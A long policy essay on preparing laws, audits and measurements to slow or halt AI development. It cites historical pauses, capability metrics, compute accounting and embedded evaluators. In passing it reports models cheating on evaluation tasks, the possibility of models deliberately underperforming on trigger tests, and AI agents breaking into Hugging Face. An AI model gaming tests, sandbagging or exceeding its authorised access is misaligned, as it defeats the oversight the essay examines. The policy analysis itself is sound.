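Drawing on 247 interviews with people in and around the US government, the political scientist John Kingdon concluded in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely separately. Specialists may refine a proposal for years while nobody in power cares about the problem it would solve. Then an accident, an election or a scandal briefly brings the three together, which Kingdon called a policy window. Advocates with a finished proposal can get it adopted then, but attention has usually moved on by the time others have drafted theirs.

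American law on oil spills developed this way. Congress had argued for about 15 years over who should pay for spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later and took a good deal from the earlier bills.

A disaster does not have this effect on its own. Thomas Birkland compared several kinds of disaster in *After Disaster* (1997). Scientists and engineers who worked on earthquakes used each new earthquake to press for measures they had already worked out. No comparable group pressed for measures after hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims.

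Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in the summer of 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), the legal scholar Roberta Romano found that the law's main corporate governance rules were proposals that their supporters had promoted for years, and that most of the available research suggested they would not work. Other scholars read the research differently. But if Romano is right, Congress adopted the proposals because they were available and the crisis left no time to check them.

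At the end of 2026, the broad restrictions on AI are closer to ready than the narrow ones. The Sanders proposals on data centres and superintelligence are already bills, with definitions and conditions for ending the restrictions, while the AI Futures Project's compute quotas and Amodei's waiting period exist mainly as essays. Immediately after a catastrophe, a senator who wanted a halt could reintroduce an existing bill, but one who wanted a waiting period would first have to find a workable definition of AI research.

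### Germany after Fukushima

A government can restrict a technology within days of a disaster, as Germany did after Fukushima. An earthquake and tsunami disabled the Japanese nuclear plant on 11 March 2011. Four days later, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government announced that the seven oldest of Germany's 17 reactors would close for three months while experts reviewed their safety. An eighth, already out of service, stayed shut.

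The government had chosen the reactors by age, which anyone could check, before examining their safety. In May its Reactor Safety Commission reported that German plants were generally better protected than Fukushima against floods and power failures, and that their weaknesses varied from plant to plant. That summer, parliament still closed all eight reactors permanently and set closing dates for the other nine.

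An earlier German government had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Merkel's coalition had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the Fukushima disaster. When public opinion turned, her government returned to something close to the older timetable, much as Kingdon's account would predict.

Officials had not prepared the temporary shutdown itself. German courts later ruled that the order closing one plant, Biblis, was unlawful, partly because the authorities had not given the operator a proper hearing first. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion to settle their claims over the phase-out.

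People who fear that an AI pause would never end can point to Germany, where a three-month shutdown of nuclear reactors became permanent. The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because German authorities already licensed every reactor, knew where each one was and could see whether it was running. A government that wanted to stop dangerous AI research overnight would have no comparable list of projects.

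### The pause on gain-of-function research

In biology, gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The disputed kind makes viruses more dangerous in order to learn how they might evolve. In 2011 two research groups produced bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014 accidents at US government laboratories, including one involving anthrax, revived the argument about whether such work was safe.

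On 17 October 2014, the U.S. government immediately stopped new federal funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause would last until the government adopted a new policy, which it hoped to do within a year.

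On paper, this was a fairly precise measure. It did not apply to computer simulations, experiments on isolated genes, or routine influenza monitoring, according to the U.S. Government (2014) answers to common questions, published in November. Researchers under government contracts had to stop, while those with existing grants were asked to pause voluntarily. Privately funded laboratories were under no obligation to stop.

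Its definition caused problems immediately. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder, identified 18 projects that might be covered and asked the scientists for their own assessment. One of those affected was the virologist Ralph Baric. MERS does not make mice ill, so he was altering the virus to sicken them, which would let researchers test vaccines and drugs on them. He was not trying to change how it spread, but the restriction applied to viruses that became more dangerous in any mammal, WFDD reported, so it covered his work.

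Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the bird flu experiments, also received stop-work orders. Instead of requesting an exemption, he asked the government to define the worrying experiments better so that he could carry on with the rest, according to WGBH's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014).

After two months, the NIH let five MERS studies in mice and two influenza studies resume, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014). The pause halted 21 projects in total, and ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS, eventually received exceptions, according to TheBlaze (2017). Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that NIH director Francis Collins thought the other 11 were "probably obsolete" by the time the pause ended.

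Officials granted exceptions to urgent research, which can be dangerous, while harmless projects with no urgent purpose did not qualify. The exceptions therefore do not show that almost half the research covered by the pause should have been left out. The mouse studies are better evidence of over-inclusion, because the definition covered them by an accident of wording.

Officials also had to decide hard cases one at a time, and experts reading the same definition and the same grant could disagree. In May 2016 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH, told EcoHealth Alliance that one of its coronavirus grants might include research covered by the pause. NIAID's letter (2016) singled out experiments on how coronaviruses move between species. Grant managers and a review committee later decided that the work was not covered, according to *NIH committee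 green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, published by U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group critical of this research.

Writing the permanent policy took far longer than planned. The government had allowed six months for an expert board and public meetings to produce recommendations, and three more to turn them into a policy. The recommendations took about 20 months and the policy another 18. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, after more than three years.

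The new framework dropped the list of three viruses. It covered any enhanced pathogen likely to be both highly virulent and capable of uncontrollable spread in humans, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). The focus on humans avoided the problem with mice. A department-level panel would review each project before it received money, using eight criteria that included whether a safer experiment could answer the same question.

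The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued that scientists could always meet that last criterion by asking a question that only a dangerous experiment can settle, such as whether one particular strain might easily evolve to spread between ferrets. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University would have preferred to see the framework working before the pause ended. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports both criticisms.

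If officials had had the 2017 framework in 2014, they could have reviewed 21 projects instead of halting them, which would surely have taken less than three years. The health department had written a review framework in 2013, but it covered only experiments that might make one type of bird flu spread between mammals. That scope suited the 2011 controversy but was too narrow for the worries of 2014.

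The government could enforce this pause by withholding its own money from a small number of laboratories. Frontier AI companies pay for their own research, and they and their customers would lose much more from a three-year wait. The overhang that AI developers could build up with small models does have a close parallel in this pause, though. During it, the laboratory of Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led the other bird flu experiment, identified promising mutations without using live virus. When the pause ended, he planned to propose testing their effect on how the virus replicates.

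### Asilomar

Biologists had managed the process faster 40 years earlier, without waiting for an accident. By 1973 they could cut DNA from one organism, join it to another's, and have bacteria copy the resulting recombinant DNA. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They asked only for caution with a broader group of experiments on animal DNA, and did not ask for limits on most of molecular biology. They also asked for an international meeting to decide what should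 replace the moratorium.

About 150 people, most of them biologists, held that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Their summary statement sorted experiments into four levels of estimated risk and set precautions for each. Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature needed little more than ordinary laboratory care. Experiments with DNA from animal viruses needed special facilities and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The participants continued to postpone a few experiments, such as those with genes from highly dangerous organisms.

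The NIH turned the scheme into detailed guidelines in June 1976, nearly two years after the letter. They were soon useful in a small political crisis in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA work. In July the alarmed city council halted the riskier experiments within the city and then appointed a panel of residents to study the question. The panel recommended the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the council lifted its halt in February 1977. Without graded rules to adopt, the council would have been much closer to having to choose between banning the work and allowing all of it.

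The weakened bacteria made experiments less dangerous, rather than only separating dangerous experiments from safe ones. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a secure testing environment that a misbehaving model could not leave.

Asilomar dealt with an easier problem than AI poses. A biologist could tell from a written plan whether an experiment would use a tumour virus, but nobody can tell from a training plan how a model will behave. The work was cheap, the field was small, and few companies had money at stake. The scientists most affected by the rules also wrote them, so the rule-makers had expertise but also a conflict of interest. The dangers turned out to be smaller than many had feared, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1978. This was fairly simple because officials could move a type of experiment to a lower containment level without abandoning the system.

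### Building the brakes

Governments can prepare to slow AI development without deciding to slow it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, calls this preparation "building the brakes". His paper *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) argues that the case for being able to slow development is strong, even though the case for doing so depends on the circumstances.

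Carlsmith first addresses people who oppose a slowdown but accept that there are realistic cases in which AI would destroy or disempower humanity if it developed too fast. In those cases, he writes, having no way to slow down amounts to a plan to die. Opponents can avoid this conclusion by denying that such cases are realistic, but it isn't enough to show that a slowdown would be a mistake today, because the ability to slow down might still be needed later.

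Carlsmith thinks a workable system must be able to stop development (what he calls red-lighting), let safety research continue, and approve further development once it is safe enough (green-lighting). He expects plans with a route to approval to have a better chance of adoption, though he concedes that a simple halt may appeal to some supporters.

There may not be time to impose a halt first and work out the approvals later. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of AI performance roughly every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would match the level at which the leader had stopped in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half. Progress might be slower during a halt, or faster if AI did the research. The gain-of-function pause took more than three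 years to produce a system of approvals. If an AI halt took as long, the larger of those secret projects could have caught up before officials approved anything.

Approval is easiest to arrange inside one country, where companies can submit their safety cases to an independent regulator. It is much harder between rival countries, because an assessor from one would see the other's most valuable methods and might pass them on.

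Carlsmith warns that restraint could concentrate power in one project or government, let authoritarian states catch up, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. He accepts that these harms could outweigh the benefits of the restraints actually available, even while a serious danger remained. His argument for having the ability to restrain AI development therefore depends on someone being able to recognise when not to use it.

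### Radical Optionality

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), by two lawyers at LawAI, is the most developed proposal for preparing without restricting AI development. It recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build the capacity to regulate well later. Governments would collect information from AI companies, protect whistleblowers, test models, hire experts and help companies guard against theft. None of this would noticeably slow AI development.

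One argument for designing restrictions before a crisis assumes that AI could transform society within ten years on the scale of the industrial revolution, that nobody knows what form the transformation will take, that a technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight, and that the institutions to provide it take years to build. If all four assumptions hold, a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late, and may then regulate harshly or incompetently.

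The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on these preparations. They think even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would be worth taking if it had a 5% chance of improving so large a transition. That reasoning works better for money than for political capital. A government can fund ten doubtful programmes at once, but a legislator who uses a rare opportunity to pass one AI law may not get another for years.

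Some people prefer rules that officials can update without new legislation. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a leading model, and the final training run for its base version apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, lowering the threshold would have required a new bill, whereas an agency with the power to set the threshold could have lowered it itself. But legislators had probably added the fixed amount to reassure start-ups, giving up some future precision for support at the time.

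The two lawyers also argue that even people who want stronger measures should support theirs, because a moratorium on data-centre construction had "no realistic chance" of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. Four months later, Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. This suggests that broad restrictions can arrive sooner than experts expect, which is a reason to prepare, although it does not strictly refute the lawyers because the pause was an administrative measure to protect the grid.

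A later administration can also undo preparations. The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests and security measures to the government. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. Officials dropped even this proposal after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

### Three kinds of preparation

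Opponents of "preparing to regulate" often object to different activities. A government can gather knowledge, for example by paying researchers to measure AI progress or drafting a rule that nobody enacts. It can build institutions, such as a team of trained inspectors. Or it can give an official the power to stop a training run without asking the legislature again. Unlike a draft rule, which commits nobody to anything, a power to stop training can change a company's plans before anyone uses it.

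### Will the designs go out of date?

In *A Moving Target*, AI policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that lawmakers keep writing rules for the AI of the moment, only for the technology to change. He gives the European Union's AI Act as an example. Lawmakers began with rules for particular uses of AI, then added training-compute thresholds for regulating general-purpose models. Those thresholds became less accurate as methods changed, and officials had to adjust the rules again.

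He doubts that anyone can see such changes coming. The location of chips reveals little, since the same chips can serve many methods. Economic effects are clearer, but they may appear only after a new method has made AI much more capable.

Leicht expects a law that takes effect only when a set condition is met to fail in practice, even though it seems to solve this problem. If an expert panel decides when the condition has been met, companies cannot predict what the law requires. If the trigger depends on a test, companies can train their models for the test or have them deliberately underperform on it. Politicians also get little credit for a law that does nothing until later.

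This is a strong objection to writing detailed thresholds into law years ahead, but it affects some designs more than others. A limit on pretraining compute is already out of date in important respects. A nine-month wait before AI systems are allowed to help with research would still work if training methods changed, provided developers still finished one model before starting the next. If models learned continuously, the waiting period would have no clear starting point. A cap on a company's total research compute would remain meaningful as long as progress depended on large amounts of computing.

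The objection applies less to building knowledge and institutions before a crisis. Inspectors who understand how companies work can help write a new rule when the old one fails. Leicht himself supports transparency rules and more capable government agencies, and wants more work on policy design. He adds that an attractive proposal can sometimes expand what is politically possible, so a lack of good designs can itself keep restrictions infeasible.

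The gain-of-function case supports both sides. The 2013 framework was too narrow when officials needed it, as Leicht would expect. But without a suitable framework in October 2014, officials ended up halting studies meant to help test vaccines.

### Should governments wait for actual problems?

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan before joining OpenAI, worries that early rules will be hard to undo. He told the nonprofit 80,000 Hours in an interview that "regulation invites path dependency". He thinks people are still far from understanding the problem, and that forecasters too often reason backwards from an extreme end state in which AI controls everything. He would focus more on the risks that arise along the way. A rule based on the wrong forecast could lock society into the outcome it was meant to prevent.

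Kristian Stout argues in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) that governments should act where misuse occurs, perhaps by checking the identity of customers who want access to the most sensitive capabilities, instead of overseeing AI as a whole. This would be a precise way to stop a criminal from using a model to attack a bank, but it would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they had no outside customer.

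Reacting to problems works well when the early ones are small and instructive. Airlines became safer largely because investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules. The approach is much riskier if the first serious failure could be irreversible. It also depends on a government being able to react in time. According to Winter and Bullock, hiring experts and arranging secure access to companies takes years, so a government without either can only react crudely.

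Path dependency is a problem for crisis laws too. Germany's three-month shutdown and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act both produced lasting rules. If a government's first rules are likely to stay, that is a good reason not to choose them in a panic. Ball seems to accept at least part of this argument, since he has written that it would be negligent to have no plan for a slowdown. Planning for a limit is compatible with his objection to imposing one too early.

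### Will an official with the power to halt AI use it badly?

Another worry is that people with the power to stop AI development will find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock accept that regulators given this power might see problems that do not exist. They reply that elected politicians should supervise regulators, and that keeping regulators ignorant is a poor way to restrain them. They also point out that whistleblower protection and safety tests are hard to abuse.

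That answers the objection to knowledge, and much of the objection to institutions, although an agency with hundreds of inspectors may look for more things to inspect. It does not justify an emergency power to halt AI, and Winter and Bullock deliberately left such powers out. In their view, the US government was already punishing Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation with the Department of War by misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime. A real emergency might require the same actions, such as forcing a company to change a model.

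Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors kept renewing it, so it was still in force more than 45 years later.

Whether the power to halt AI is worth creating depends on how often officials would misuse it and how much damage that would do. Suppose there is a 10% chance in a given decad​e that a halt is necessary and would prevent $1 trillion of damage. The power then saves an average of $100 billion per decade. Suppose officials would also order a needless halt in half of the other decades. If each cost $100 billion, the average loss would be $45 billion per decade, and the power would be worth having. If each cost $250 billion, perhaps because a president used the power to ruin a political opponent's company, the average loss would be about $112 billion, and the power would do more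 harm than good.

This calculation compares having the power with never having it, but in a severe crisis the legislature would probably create the power anyway. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, including surveillance powers that officials had sought without success for years. A power drafted in calmer times could at least have an expiry date, a narrow purpose and a court to review its use.

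But those limits would bind officials only until the legislature changed them. A frightened Congress could remove the expiry date as quickly as it could pass a new law. And if no crisis ever came, the country would have accepted some risk of abuse without any benefit. There is therefore a stronger case for drafting the power and debating its limits in public, without enacting it, than for granting it in advance, unless the danger could arrive faster than a legislature can vote.

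## What regulators would need to act precisely

Even with a well-drafted power to limit AI development, officials would need to be able to tell when a company had crossed the limit, check what companies told them, defend their authority in court, and have some reason to believe that the limit was in the right place. By the end of 2026, researchers and companies had started work on measurement and checking, but there were no agreed rules for counting compute, and the American government had no clear power to enforce most of the narrow limits.

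### Measuring capability

The AI Futures Project suggests measuring capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. The index combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), because any single test soon becomes too easy to distinguish the best models. Epoch assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d))), where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch then finds the values of c, d and s that best fit all the known results.

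On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with a capability score of 150 should get 50%, one at 160 about 88%, and one at 170 about 98%. Another ten points of capability would add less than two percentage points to its benchmark score, so the index needs harder benchmarks as models improve to distinguish the strongest ones.

The index ranks models well but is awkward as a legal trigger. It measures general ability, so two models with the same score may differ greatly in what they can do in biology or hacking. Small errors in the score could also shift when a limit takes effect. Suppose a limit applies from 170 points and scores are uncertain by 2.5 points either way. If the frontier rises by 15 points a year, the limit could start two months too early or too late.

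METR measures a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, running the model on the same tasks, and fitting a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time each task takes a person. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. A model that completes 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of four hours.

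The method becomes unreliable when a model can complete nearly every task in the set. METR doesn't consider readings above about 16 hours reliable because it has too few tasks that long. Suppose a model completes 80% of 16-hour tasks. Its horizon is 64 hours if its success rate falls with task length as quickly as in the last example, but 256 hours if the rate falls half as quickly, and nobody can tell which is right without longer tasks. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR's estimate of one model's horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted the tasks on which the model had cheated. A rule that started at 40 hours would have applied to that model under some scoring methods but not others.

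The most informative recent measurements come from inside Anthropic. METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index to estimate how much faster the company's models were improving than before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. A trigger set at 1.5 times the earlier pace would have gone off under METR's main analysis but not under the one that included all developers.

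Public scores would have been an even worse guide. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. A regulator relying on public results would therefore see the evidence late, and a company could delay a trigger by delaying a release.

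Even people with the same private information can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, as the company had concluded, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Lawmakers could avoid some of these disagreements by deciding which data and formula to use, and how to treat cheating, before anyone knows the result.

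The AI Futures Project would add private benchmarks that companies cannot train their models on, and give auditors the results for internal models. To catch a model that deliberately underperforms, testers could train it briefly on AI research tasks and see whether its score rises sharply. AI auditors could also search the company's records for signs that someone trained the model to underperform.

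Capability tests could also keep a compute threshold up to date. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose lowering the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier ones needed. For example, if a result that once took 10^26 operations now takes 4 × 10^25, the threshold would fall by 60%. They reject dangerous-capability tests as the main trigger for a pause because nobody can write a test for an unforeseen danger. They admit that somebody would still have to choose the benchmarks.

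### Accounting for compute

To limit research compute, regulators would need something like a set of company accounts for compute. AI companies already track their chip use closely, since chips are expensive and teams compete for them. But no common standard defines which work counts as research, and no American or European law requires a company to report how it divides its total compute.

Calero would count operations instead of money or chip-hours, because the other two measures are easier to manipulate and can affect companies unevenly. A new chip does far more work in an hour than an old one. Counting operations also requires a conversion rule, because many chips can do about twice as many in the same time if they store each number with half as many digits. Without that rule, a company that switched to shorter numbers would appear to be doing more research.

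Calero also suggests a rough check, in which an auditor subtracts the compute used for customers from the company's total and compares the remainder with the other uses the company reports. Suppose a company's chips can do 100 units of work a month and, according to its records, customers used 55. If it reports 20 units of research, ten of office work and five of idle time, ten units are missing, and the auditor can ask about them. The check fails if the company labels research as customer use. Calero proposes a separate cap on large training runs to guard against this.

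Several kinds of work fit more than one category. The treatments below follow Calero's test of whether the output benefits research, but officials could defend other choices.

| Work | Why it is hard to classify | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Writing synthetic data (training examples produced by AI) | It looks like answering a customer's requests | Research, even if another firm's chips do the work |
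| Using AI in the finance department | The same model may also help researchers | Office use, unless the output helps to build models |
| Making models cheaper to run | Customers benefit, but so does every later experiment | Research |
| Watching the company's own AI agents for misbehaviour | It is a safety measure and also a cost of doing the research | Safety, with a limit on how much of a safety quota it can fill |
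| Failed training runs | They produce no model, but researchers learn from them | Research |

Safety research is the hardest category for regulators, so the AI Futures Project would have companies publish it. Auditors would still see all the records, including anything a company was allowed to withhold, and would make sure the company published any advance in capability. A company could also meet its safety research quota by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

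The group thinks a second design is competitive with publication. Auditors would confirm that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using its discoveries in its main models. Officials would then adjust the quota to account for that gain. This design would let researchers work on secret production code, but it would again require the expert judgment that publication was meant to avoid.

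### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers mostly examined a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, adds that much of the risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model.

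Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic has come closer to doing so. In October, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risk, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise those redactions publicly, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

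OpenAI announced four partners in November and gave them narrower assignments. One of them, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

| Company | Evaluator | Assignment | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess and report on risk | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
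| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Review the chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Accenture's AI business, Faculty | Test models and try to defeat safeguards | Anthropic pays it, and Accenture has other business with Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people spend four months looking for covert subversion by models | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff whom it has not pre-approved |
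| OpenAI | METR | Examine the largest reinforcement learning run, and test monitoring | Covers only the selected run at first |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Monitor and debug training runs | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of OpenAI's assessors could read its internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot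 publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so, which is useful, but readers still would not know what the employee had said.

The reports published so far show that outsiders can reach critical conclusions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all let METR examine their most capable internal models.

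METR's November study of Anthropic's research went deeper, taking the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the acceleration could give other developers "a roadmap", and said the study was separate from the embedded-evaluator commitment (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

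McCandlish has a reasonable argument against full publication, but not against showing the evidence to a regulator. Bank examiners read confidential records without publishing them, and AI inspectors could work under similar secrecy rules. The unredacted version of Transluce's findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but no public official currently has a right to see it.

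Most of the published assignments also concern alignment, safeguards and the quality of risk reports. None involves checking how a company divides its compute or whether it uses a new model in AI research, and the narrow limits would depend on those checks. The evaluators' access could make such audits possible, but the audits would need accountants and data-centre engineers as well as safety researchers.

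Evaluators' independence is also weak, since companies choose them and can end voluntary arrangements. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators wants to exclude firms that do other significant business with the laboratories they assess. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, but nonprofits may not have enough money to inspect every frontier company. A government could charge the companies a fee and choose the evaluators itself.

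### Whistleblowers and technical checks

Employees can report things that a small audit team would miss, if they feel safe doing so. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot judge the dismissals from the public statements, but a law could prevent similar disputes by naming an official to whom any employee may give confidential evidence.

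Some chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can sign a statement about which program it ran. An auditor could compare these statements with what the company reports. A company could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that a claim about its computing was true without revealing the model or data, though such proofs are still very slow for large models. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors and government enforcement would be enough within one country, and regards these tools as extra protection.

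AI systems could also do some of the auditing. An auditor could have a system read a company's confidential code, record the system's answer to an agreed question, and then erase its memory, which can't be done to a human inspector. The company and the regulator would both have to trust that nobody had tampered with the system.

### Why states need stronger checks than companies do

A government can fine or prosecute a company that cheats, but a government that cheats on a treaty controls its own police, can intimidate whistleblowers, and may be able to alter chips or build a secret data centre. The other side therefore needs evidence that does not depend on anyone's honesty.

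Network taps, which record the traffic on cables between servers, could supply some of the information regulators need. Chips usually exchange much more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so the traffic helps show which they are doing. The taps would have to protect customers' privacy, and both governments would have to trust them.

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe controls that act on the chips themselves. Under offline licensing, a chip does a permitted amount of work and then stops until it receives a new coded licence. A fixed-set design lets chips communicate at high speed only within a small group, which makes a very large training run impractical. A registry would track each chip from factory to owner. They concede that some of these mechanisms, particularly those that need new hardware, are not ready for use.

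Hardware controls can also make a restriction less precise. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) observe in *Mapping AI Policy* that an intervention loses precision the further it acts from the final use of AI. Preventing chips from being connected in large groups, for example, blocks the training of large climate models as well as dangerous AI models. A tap that only reports what chips are doing avoids this problem, because negotiators can still decide which activities to prohibit.

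None of this equipment would find a data centre that nobody had declared. The AI Futures Project calls such hidden capacity "dark compute" and wants governments to start limiting it now. Every untracked chip sold before an agreement makes the eventual count less reliable.

### What American law allows

The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could already impose a slowdown. It names one law that might help, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which could be used to control the supply of compute. The act lets a president put defence orders ahead of other business, allocate materials and facilities for national defence, and demand information from industry. President Joe Biden used these information powers to require reports from AI developers, in an order that Trump revoked.

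Stopping a training run would stretch the act much further. Defenders of such an order could argue that a president who can allocate scarce chips to defence can also direct them away from dangerous research. Opponents would reply that Congress wrote the law to promote production, not prevent it, and that the law restricts the president's control over ordinary civilian markets. Companies would surely cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress for regulation of great economic and political importance.

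They could also cite *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to avoid a strike during the Korean War. The ruling came less than two months after the seizure. A disputed order might therefore hold for a few weeks in an emergency, but it would be a poor basis for a slowdown lasting years. Most of the Defense Production Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

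Other laws cover parts of the problem. Export controls apply to chips and technology sent abroad, and can apply to technology shared with foreign employees in the United States, but they give officials no general power over domestic training. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives the public about its safety practices, and it has opened an investigation into the AI laboratories, but it cannot use that power to decide how fast they develop AI.

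States might act first. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court that agreed with him could order changes at OpenAI. Such an order would target the company precisely, but it would depend on what judges understood about AI research, and other developers could continue as before.

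A lasting national system would need a law from Congress. The law could require companies to admit auditors, make a waiting period or compute limit binding, fund an agency to enforce it, and set penalties. It could also specify what evidence officials need before they order a halt and how quickly a court must review the order. Without such provisions, even a regulator with excellent measurements might only be able to publish them.

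### When companies agree among themselves

A company may slow down on its own, but agreeing with competitors to do so could violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements between rivals to produce less as among the clearest violations. A safety justification may not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the argument and said that Congress, not the profession, had to decide whether competition was harmful.

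Companies take less legal risk when they share information about security threats or jointly write testing standards, though the risk still depends on the details. They can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter does not bind private plaintiffs or foreign authorities.

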